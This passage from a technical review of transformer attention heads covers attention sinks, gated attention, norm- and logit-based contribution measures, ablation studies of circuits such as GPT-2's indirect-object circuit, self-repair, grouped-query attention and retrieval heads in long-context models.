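| One per head | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| On the values, before the weighted sum | 29.7% |
| Same for every input | 36.4% |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The last row is the most informative. A gate that can't close barely changes the sink, as the no-op theory predicts. The gates that work best let each head switch itself off at some positions and not others.

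The best gate also lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 6.03 to 5.76. It raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 58.8% to 60.8%. The largest gain came when Qiu and colleagues extended the context of smaller models to 128,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the ordinary one scored 31.7. Before the extension, the two scored nearly the same at 32,000 tokens, so sinks may do little harm at the lengths a model was trained on. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use this gated design.

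Another fix changes softmax itself by adding 1 to the denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_n \exp(s_{in})},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score. With three scores of −4, each position now gets a weight of 0.017 instead of 0.33, and the head writes very little. Su and colleagues report that this change cut first-token attention from 65% to 3.3% in one study. Other designs learn the sink explicitly. When researchers gave GPT-2 an extra learned key and value to attend to, it no longer formed sinks on real tokens.

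These designs make attention maps cleaner but change how to read them. In a gated model, a head can put 0.9 of its weight on a relevant word and still pass on almost nothing from it because its gate is nearly shut. The map doesn't show the gate. With the extra 1 in the denominator, the weights no longer sum to 1, and a low total is a sign that the head is idle.

It is less clear whether existing sink heads are wasted capacity. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, found that 31% to 44% of heads in four BLOOM models attended mostly to the first token. Schallon reset and retrained 108 of these heads in one model, and all 108 stopped doing so. When the retraining used ordinary web text, perplexity on similar text improved from 32.4 to 29.3, but perplexity on a separate set of prompts worsened from 21.5 to 29.6. The heads can evidently learn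 to do something else, but it isn't obvious that this improves the model.

Schallon also seems to have the explanation for the pattern backwards. BLOOM penalizes a head's score for each token of distance, and Schallon attributes the collapse to steep penalties. But by the formula in the paper, the affected heads have the gentlest penalties, down to 0.004 per token, compared with 0.71 for the first head in each layer. A gentle penalty makes the distant first token easier to reach, which seems a more natural reason for these heads to concentrate on it.

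### Measuring the size of what moves

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length, or norm, of the vector that a head adds for each position:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert .$$

Take the three-position head with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose that the first position is a sink:

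| Position | Weight | Length of $W_O v_j$ | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "delightful" | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| "film" | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 |

The position with the largest weight contributes least. The entropy is still 0.80 nats, as it would be if all three vectors had the same length.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT heads often attend heavily to [SEP], a special token that separates passages, but its contributions were small. Higher attention weights on [SEP] tended to go with shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors, which reduces their contributions. Frequency rank, which is higher for rarer words, had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight.

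They then tested the measure against human judgements, using a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution, and checked whether human annotators had matched the same pair. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. This modest gain suggests that some of the apparent noise in attention maps comes from ignoring the values.

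A vector's length is still a crude measure, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector can point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. Scoring heads by how much their output contributes to the answer deals with the second problem.

### How many heads are idle?

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested which measurements find heads that a model can do without, using 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They took six measurements: the average weight on the first token, the average entropy, the length of the first token's value, the average length of all values, the length of the head's output at the last position, and the average length of its output. They used each measurement both on its own and relative to other heads in the same layer, which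 made 12 scores. For each score, they zeroed the heads it marked as inactive on each input and checked how many they could zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

First-token weight identified an average of 4.6% of heads that could be zeroed, compared with 12.2% for the best of the other scores in each model. This comparison somewhat favors the other scores because it selects the best one for each model after the results are known, but some of the gaps are too large for this to explain fully. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first-token weight identified 1.0% of heads, while relative output length identified 11.0%. Relative output length was the best score in eight of the 14 models.

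The scores also picked out different heads. When each score marked about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than a fifth of the heads marked by any score based on values, outputs or entropy were also marked by the first-token score. A head can output almost nothing by spreading its attention over several tokens with short value vectors, and a test for first-token sinks will miss it.

Many sink heads probably do useful work with the weight they don't put on the first token. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B put at least 0.8 of their weight on the first token. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero only 8.6% of that model's heads before accuracy suffered when they chose heads by first-token weight, or 17.1% when they chose by relative output length. The two studies used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The head in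 the worked example puts 0.7 of its weight on the sink, and its output still comes mostly from "delightful" and "film".

"Inactive" here means inactive on one input, and different heads are inactive on different texts. On average, 14% of heads could be zeroed on a test of pronouns and 21% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. All three tests are multiple choice, so the model only has to rank a few answers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues expect zeroing heads to be riskier when a model writes a long answer, because one bad token can spoil everything after it.

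### Information from other words

Even when a head moves a lot of information from a position, that information may not be about the word there. For example, when the induction head reads from "sat", the vector there already contains "cat". Similarly, a later head might attend to a word with little meaning, such as "a", because an earlier head stored something useful at that position.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) showed how quickly this mixing makes attention maps unreliable. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets", where the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word with a blank and measured the effect on the prediction. The rank correlation between this effect and the attention the word received was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, slightly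 negative in the third and fourth, and only 0.29 in the last.

Sinks seem to slow the mixing. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the vectors at other positions shifted. The effect spread much further when they removed the marker at the start. They argue that deep models need sinks to keep the vectors at different positions from becoming too similar. In their training runs, models trained on only 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts formed many.

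### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the original words. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer $\ell$ into a single matrix of weights, $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$. They then assume that half of each position's vector comes from attention and half from what was already in the residual stream:

$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar\alpha^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I .$$

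Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together, from the last layer down to the first. This multiplies the weights along each path from the output to a word, then adds up the products for all the paths. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the most that could flow from each word to the output, so a single path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe.

In layer 1 of a simplified two-layer version of the "cat sat" example, "sat" gives 0.9 of its weight to "cat" and 0.1 to itself, while the final position attends only to itself. In layer 2, the final position gives 0.8 to "sat" and 0.2 to itself.

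| | Earlier "cat" | "sat" | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 attention | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rollout | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Flow | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Unlike the layer 2 map, both methods show that "cat" could have mattered. The flow figures add up to more than 1 because "cat" and "sat" can each use the full capacity of the same connection. But neither method can show that an induction head uses "cat" to find the right place and copies "sat", because both use only the attention weights.

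In the verb experiment, the correction worked well. By the last layer, the correlation with the effect of blanking words was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, against 0.29 for raw attention. The correction helped much less on a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods with gradients and none of the correlations they reported was above 0.14.

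The problem is bigger in language models that can't look ahead. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour early tokens in such models, and sinks make this far worse. Suppose every position in a 32-layer model puts half of its average attention weight on the first token. In each layer, rollout moves a quarter of the other words' remaining credit to the first token. After 32 layers, those words have only $0.75^{32}$, or about 0.01%, of the total credit left. Because rollout ignores value vectors, it credits the sink with information that never moved.

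*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that generates text and tested it on passages from a question-answering dataset. Rollout's average precision was 23 out of 100, against 74 for the paper's own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. *AtMan* ruled out attention flow as too slow for large models. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text makes it 16 times slower.

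Rollout also produces the same map whichever answer is in question, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, so it can't show why a model preferred "Paris" to "London". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still finds it useful for studying how attention is organised across layers, but specifies that "influence" means influence within the rollout approximation, which may differ from what the model's vectors do.

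### Low entropy in busy and idle heads

A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows why we can't determine from concentration whether a head is working. Barbero and colleagues found that this head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. Its entropy is low in both cases, but it writes a lot in the first and very little in the second, because the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest.

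Leaving the first token out of the entropy calculation only partly helps. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink, and OLMo-2-7B uses two sinks. Rescaling the remaining weights can also make an idle head look active. If a head gives a weight of 0.99 to the sink and 0.01 to "delightful", dropping the sink and rescaling turns the 0.01 into 1, which gives an entropy of zero.

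High entropy is no better as a sign that a head is inactive, because heads in early layers often spread their attention widely and those layers tend to be important. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 12 scores, including average entropy, with low values marking a head as inactive. Average entropy was not the best score for any of the 14 models on any of the three benchmarks.

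## Is a behaviour carried by only a few heads?

Answering this question takes ablation, because a model may not need a head that has a striking attention pattern.

Studies from 2019 found that models could do without many of their heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the heads of a translation model one at a time. In the encoder, which reads the source sentence, only eight of the 96 heads significantly changed translation quality when removed, and for four of those eight, quality improved. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) offers one explanation for such improvements. It proves that removing a head can help one task and harm another, even when training has found the best joint solution for both.

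Removing many heads at once did more harm. Michel and colleagues could prune about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT before performance fell sharply. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-Russian model, and its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality out of 100, fell by only 0.15 points. They used further training to select which heads to remove, so the rest of the model could adjust, whereas Michel and colleagues pruned finished models without retraining them. The number of heads a model needs therefore depends partly on whether it can adapt to losing the others.

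### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads responsible for a single behaviour. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name's log-probability is 3.56 nats higher, which corresponds to being about 35 times as probable.

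To find the heads responsible, the researchers paired each sentence with a version that had three unrelated names and so no right answer. They then used path patching, which replaces one head's output on the original sentence with its output on the altered one, but only along the direct route to a chosen destination. If the margin falls, the head was sending useful information to that destination.

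The search worked backwards from the output. Patching each head's path to the logits identified three heads that copy the right name (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9) and two that lower its logit. Patching the paths into the three copying heads' queries then identified four heads that steer them away from "John". Finally, patching the paths into those four heads' values identified the heads that detect the repeated name.

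| Class | Heads | Where they read | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | From the word after the first "John" to "John" | Record which name came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | From the last word to the second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
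| Name mover | 3 | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The resulting circuit, a set of connected components that carries out a behaviour, has 26 heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) calls it one of the earliest and best-known examples of circuit analysis. Whether 26 is "a few" depends on what is counted. The circuit includes 18% of the model's 144 heads, but most of them matter at only one position in the sentence, and Wang and colleagues report that it includes only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position.

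A name mover's attention pattern is a good guide to what the head writes. Name movers give the right name 0.59 of their attention on average, and the more attention they give a name, the more they raise its score (a correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also checked the OV circuits by simulating full attention to a name. The name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers attend to the same name but lower its score, so their attention maps alone would wrongly suggest that they raise it.

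If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as the circuit implies, then repeating "Mary" should cause more wrong answers. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" again instead, the rate was 0.4%.

Wang and colleagues then replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, and the remaining circuit kept 87% of the margin. But a simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, did about as well, so this test couldn't detect missing heads. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checks whether the two behave alike. In the worst case they found, the two margins differed by 3.09 nats, nearly the whole original margin, so even this detailed account leaves out a lot of what the model can do when heads are removed.

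### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads were now supplying the name. They picked the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Four closely resembled the originals, and two attended equally to both names and copied both.

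This compensation is known as self-repair, and it isn't limited to one task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found it between whole layers during factual recall, where removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of training text. It compared what a head adds directly to the right token's logit with how far that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 2 nats but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but removing them still had a small, noticeable effect.

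When heads are ablated one at a time, a primary head looks unimportant because backup heads compensate for its loss, and a backup head looks unimportant because the primary head is still working. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) address this by measuring each head's effect before and after removing the primary heads, then ranking heads by the increase. On the GPT-2 circuit, this ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the method was detecting backups for the primary heads rather than a general response to damage.

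In their prompts, removing the name movers lowered a margin of 2.57 by just 0.28. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate removals. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) found something similar by testing all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the circuit. Name movers 9.9 and 10.0 scored slightly below zero on ordinary patching but contributed a lot in combination with other heads.

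Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of self-repair comes from components that follow the same rule before and after an ablation, rather than from backups that switch on when another part fails. Suppose head A adds 3 nats to the right answer, and a later component B always subtracts a third of whatever A adds. Together they contribute 2. Removing A takes away its 3 nats but also the 1 that B subtracts, so the answer loses only 2. B seems to have repaired a third of the damage, although its rule hasn't changed.

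Ahmad and colleagues tested this by gradually weakening a signal and measuring how later components responded. The response of a component that switches on should stay flat and then jump, while the response of one like B should follow a straight line. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 components they examined had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between fairly well. In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the rule, and all seven opposed the signal. The results are weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because the components on the true-or-false task were chosen because they write truth-related words, and most were individual neurons or directions rather than whole heads.

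### Grouped-query attention, and Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5 is the most direct attempt to explain why some behaviours seem to depend on fewer heads than others. Venkatesh attributes the difference to how the heads are built. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values, while in Qwen2.5 several query heads share one set of keys and values. This design, called grouped-query attention, reduces the number of keys and values the model must store while generating text. *GQA* (2023) introduced it as a compromise between standard attention and an earlier design in which all the heads in a layer share the same keys and values.

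In a layer with $h$ query heads and $n$ key-value heads, each key-value head serves $r = h/n$ query heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer, so query heads 0 to 5 share the first key-value head and 6 to 11 share the second. Query heads that share a key-value head use the same keys and values, but each has its own attention weights because its queries differ.

Venkatesh tested three models from each family on indirect objects, repeated random tokens (induction) and facts such as the capital of France. The table gives the heads-to-80% counts. "Shared facts" are facts that every model in the family got right, and "own facts" are facts that the particular model got right.

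| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Shared facts | Own facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

(Pythia-160M couldn't do the induction task in the first place. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts, the paper's text gives eight ablations where its table gives one.)

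Venkatesh concludes that architecture matters more than scale. In two of the Qwen2.5 models, removing the top head for the indirect object task made the model prefer the wrong name, but removing a random head from the middle layers did no damage.

Grouped-query attention may not be the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The fact tests differed too, since the shared set contained 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5, and only Qwen2.5 received them as questions and answers. The choice of facts can greatly change the result even within one architecture. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the shared facts but only 4 on its own set. A fairer test would train the same model with and without shared keys and values. *GQA* describes a starting point that takes less compute, in which the keys and values of a finished multi-head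 model are averaged and the model is then trained a little more.

Another problem is what counts as one head. Removing one key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables six or seven query heads. The five top-scoring heads for indirect objects in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all belong to the same group. Counting query heads, the comparison at about 1.5 billion parameters changes considerably:

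| | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, as reported | Qwen2.5-1.5B, in query heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Induction | 22 | 6 | up to 36 |
| Shared facts | 50 | 1 | 6 |

Only the gap on facts clearly remains. Key-value heads are real components, so it is reasonable to count them, but some of the apparent concentration comes from using a larger unit. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removed individual query heads from Llama-3.1-8B, which also uses grouped-query attention. The model lost 36% of its accuracy on maths problems when they removed one head, and 62% when they removed five. The task is different, but the result shows that a model with shared keys and values doesn't always collapse when it loses one head.

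### A bottleneck in the first layer

The gap on facts is also hard to interpret because the same key-value group in layer 0 ranks first for both indirect objects and facts in the two larger Qwen2.5 models. Every later layer depends on the output of the heads in layer 0, so removing this group might ruin almost anything the model does. If so, calling it a circuit for names or for facts would be misleading.

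Venkatesh's controls removed heads elsewhere in the model, which shows that the location matters, but the study didn't measure an unrelated ability, such as predicting ordinary text, with the layer-0 group removed. It is also unclear how much one key experiment removed, because the paper attributes a 97.2% loss of factual accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B to removing a single key-value head in one passage and all the heads in layer 0 in another.

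Other studies suggest that the bottleneck isn't specific to names and facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the group consists of query heads 0 to 6. Bair and colleagues found that removing only head 3 from the instruction-tuned version lowered accuracy by 40.5 percentage points on maths and 43.5 on code. Scores on general benchmarks fell by only 5.1 points, so the model doesn't need that head for everything, but removing the whole group could well have a larger effect. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found that head 0 of the same group led a set of five heads that the model needed for arithmetic with clock times.

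Patching and ablation give different results on the indirect object task. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, used patching to search the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for circuits, with five pairs of prompts that differed in which person gave the item. The two heads found most often were in late layers. Head 9 of layer 25 appeared in all five circuits, and head 6 of layer 19 appeared in four. Five pairs is a small sample, but there is a good reason for patching and ablation to disagree.

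Suppose a component adds $a$ to the margin on the first prompt and $b$ on the second. Patching its output from the first prompt into the second changes the margin by $a - b$, while zeroing it on the second removes $b$. If a layer-0 head adds 5 on both prompts, patching has no effect, but zeroing lowers the margin by 5. If a late head adds 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second, patching changes the margin by 6. Patching therefore finds the heads that distinguish Mary from John, while zeroing also finds heads that add to the margin on both prompts.

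This probably explains much of the difference between Khemais's late heads and Venkatesh's layer-0 bottleneck. Venkatesh used zero ablation, so repeating the experiment with mean ablation would help show whether the models were missing a constant contribution or information about the task.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A group of heads is necessary for a behaviour if the model loses the behaviour without them. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the other heads are removed, and specific if removing the group leaves other abilities intact. A group can pass one of these tests and fail another. GPT-2's name movers aren't necessary, because backup heads take over when they are removed, but the circuit they belong to is nearly sufficient if the MLPs are left in place. Wang and colleagues found that the model fails without the MLPs after the first layer.

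Bair and colleagues tested all three properties. They removed random sets of heads, measured accuracy, and used a regression to estimate how much each head contributed. For maths problems, this took as few as 100 evaluations of the model. Removing the five top-ranked maths heads from Qwen2.5-7B lowered its score by 60.5 points on school maths problems but only 1.0 on general benchmarks. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top five lowered the maths score by 40.6 points, compared with about 6 for five random heads. Replacing the top heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros still lowered it by 36.3 points, so the drop didn't come mainly from zero being an unnatural value for those outputs.

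Those results are good evidence that the heads are necessary and fairly specific. But the heads weren't sufficient, because models that kept the task's heads and lost most of the others performed poorly. The regression also assumes that the heads' effects are additive, so it would probably miss backup heads.

The specificity also needs qualifying, because Bair and colleagues first filtered out "universal heads" that affected many tasks. Removing one of these, head 29 of layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, lowered scores by 81.3 points on maths, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on general benchmarks, so testing only maths would have made it look like a maths head. Without it, the model often repeated a sentence when solving maths problems and answered every problem in one coding test with the same function for checking prime numbers.

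How specific a head seems also depends on which other tasks researchers test. Quirke screened three models on five kinds of computation and a set of facts, and in 13 of the 18 combinations found five heads whose removal selectively damaged the target. One head in Qwen2.5-7B accounted for most of the maths result, but broader tests of the model's generated text showed that the damage wasn't specific to arithmetic.

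Even a necessary and specific head may not carry the information that researchers attribute to it. Removing the five heads for clock-time arithmetic worsened Qwen2.5-7B's performance by 1.875 nats on that task and by at most 0.486 on the others. Restoring the leading head's normal output at the prompt positions undid 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke tested whether this head signals addition or subtraction by moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The addition answer's log-probability rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the output came from another subtraction prompt. The head seems to have carried general context from the prompt, not an instruction to add.

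### How focused are the important heads?

A behaviour can depend on a single head that spreads its attention evenly, as in the earlier film-review example. But the few heads that carry a behaviour can also have concentrated attention. Voita and colleagues describe the most important heads in their translation model as "confident", their term for heads whose largest attention weight tends to be high. GPT-2's name movers are also fairly focused, although two of the heads that can replace them divide their attention equally between the right name and the wrong one.

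Venkatesh's induction results show that a model can have a sharply focused induction head without relying on only a few heads for induction. The score given for each model's strongest induction head appears to be its average attention weight on the token to copy. The scores are 0.88 and 0.77 for the two larger Pythia models, and between 0.87 and 0.97 for Qwen2.5. The best heads are therefore sharply focused in both families, yet Pythia needed many more ablations than Qwen2.5. Pythia-160M has a head that puts 0.67 of its weight on the right token even though the model can't do the task.

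A head that attends sharply to an irrelevant token may still be needed. Head 31 of layer 0 in Llama-3.1-8B puts nearly all its attention on the marker at the start of the text, as idle heads usually do, but removing it lowered the model's code score by 47 points. Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help later heads form attention sinks, but they haven't confirmed this.

An attention map can mislead even when ablation has shown that a head matters. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examined heads that work against the right answer when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. These heads can attend more to formatting tokens, yet most of their effect comes from the examples' content. For one of them, shuffling the values while keeping the attention weights fixed weakened this effect, so it depended on what the head copied as well as where it attended.

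## Which heads fetch an answer from a long text, and can attention find them?

Retrieval from long texts is the best-tested case, because researchers plant the answer and so know which words a useful head should attend to. They can choose one set of heads by where the heads attend and another by what the heads output, then remove each set and compare the damage.

### Needles and the retrieval score

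In the needle-in-a-haystack task, the experimenter inserts one sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question whose answer appears only in the needle. One popular needle is the claim that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this task to define retrieval heads, and their method is the starting point for most later work. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if its largest attention weight falls inside the needle and the token there is the one the model is writing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens for which head $h$ got credit, the head's retrieval score is

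$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that gets credit for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

Depending on the model, 45% to 73% of heads scored exactly zero, and only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head. Further training barely changed which heads these were, and the scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions had a correlation above 0.8. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, which is unsurprising because heads are numbered arbitrarily in models trained separately.

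The score depends only on attention weights and tokens, so a head could score well by attending to the right word even if its output didn't help the model answer. Wu and colleagues therefore masked the top heads and tested the models on new needles. Masking 50 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's test score below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered it much less. Masking a few heads made answers incomplete, mentioning the sandwich but not the park, and masking more led the models to make up fluent answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

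Masking retrieval heads affected more than the recall of planted sentences. It lowered Mistral-7B's score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. It also hurt written step-by-step reasoning, where the model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps. It had little effect when the model answered the same kinds of problem directly, presumably from memory.

Self-repair doesn't preserve the models' accuracy in these tests. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) masked the heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were copying from the needle at each step. Other retrieval heads took over some of the copying, but accuracy still fell from 1 to 0 as the number of masked heads rose to 20.

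*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets out what such results need to be convincing. The intervention has to remove only the intended head, the performance measure needs room to rise or fall, and the comparison should use matched control heads and data not used to choose the heads. Wu and colleagues used new data, but their random control heads didn't come from the same layers as the retrieval heads.

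*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images as well as text, and included a layer-matched control. Masking 58 retrieval heads, again 5% of the total, caused severe failures at every text length and needle position. The heads also kept their role as texts grew. On texts of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, masking heads identified on 8,000-token texts lowered accuracy to 0.0% for images and 9.1% for text.

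### Answers that the model can't simply copy

The retrieval score rewards copying, but many questions can't be answered by copying alone. Suppose a long text contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower". A model can answer "Where does Yuki live?" by copying the end of the sentence, which is literal retrieval. Answering "Who lives in Paris?" is non-literal retrieval, because the question shares no important words with the sentence and the model has to connect them using the fact that the tower is in Paris.

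For the second question, a head might read from "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", because earlier layers can store information about the start of a sentence at positions near its end. This doesn't raise the head's retrieval score, since the word it reads isn't the word the model writes.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measured how much this matters using NoLiMa, a needle test that uses non-literal questions. The highest retrieval score of any head fell from 0.97 on the standard task to 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the drop to the scoring rule rather than to any change in how the heads retrieve. Part of the drop may occur because the original formula divides by the length of the needle, so a one-word answer can earn only a small score even if a head copies it perfectly.

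Other evidence suggests that copying words and copying meanings use partly different heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separated heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole concept, and replaced each group's output with its average. The token heads mattered for reproducing text word for word, and the concept heads for tasks that depend on word meaning.

One response is to keep using attention but stop requiring the words to match. *DySCO* (2026) describes a detector of this kind, QRHead, which adds up each head's attention from the question to the context in realistic tasks. Gema and colleagues instead measured each head's output.

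### Scoring a head by its contribution to the answer

Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), starts from the vector that a head adds for each position. Let $u_y$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for the correct answer token $y$. The contribution of position $j$, through one head, to that token's logit is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \; u_y \cdot (W_O v_j).$$

The attention weight $\alpha_j$ comes from the QK circuit and the rest comes from the OV circuit. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the same vector, whereas LOCOS counts only the part that raises or lowers the answer's logit.

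Gema and colleagues illustrate the difference with two heads that both read from "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". Head A gives it a weight of 0.30 but contributes about 0, because its output points in an unrelated direction. Head B gives it a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3. Choosing by attention would pick head A, although only head B helps to produce the answer. (The numbers are illustrative, not measurements.)

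The next step is to compare the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of $m$ tokens in a text of $N$, the score at one step is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{m}{N-m} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j .$$

The fraction scales the second sum down to the length of the needle. In another illustrative example, a 12-token needle sits in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens. The score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. LOCOS averages such scores over the steps where the model wrote a correct answer token.

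The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer wherever they attend, for example because it is a common word. In the example, the needle contributed far more than its length would suggest, but the rest of the text still contributed 12 times as much in total. A head can therefore score high without getting most of its contribution from the needle.

LOCOS also doesn't account for what later layers do to a head's output. A later component might cancel that output, or an MLP might turn an apparently unrelated vector into the answer. LOCOS therefore tends to give higher scores to heads near the end of the model, whose output passes through fewer layers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads were all in layers 29 to 34.

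### What happens when these heads can't find the needle

To test the heads, Gema and colleagues replaced each chosen head's query with a fixed average. The head could still pass on information from the tokens it attended to, but the surrounding words no longer determined which tokens those were. They describe the resulting attention as roughly uniform. A fixed query could instead concentrate attention on the first token, whose key matches almost any query, but in either case the head can no longer search for the needle.

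Changing the heads' attention pattern while leaving their OV circuits alone is more informative than zeroing their output, because any drop in performance then shows that the answer depended on where the heads attended.

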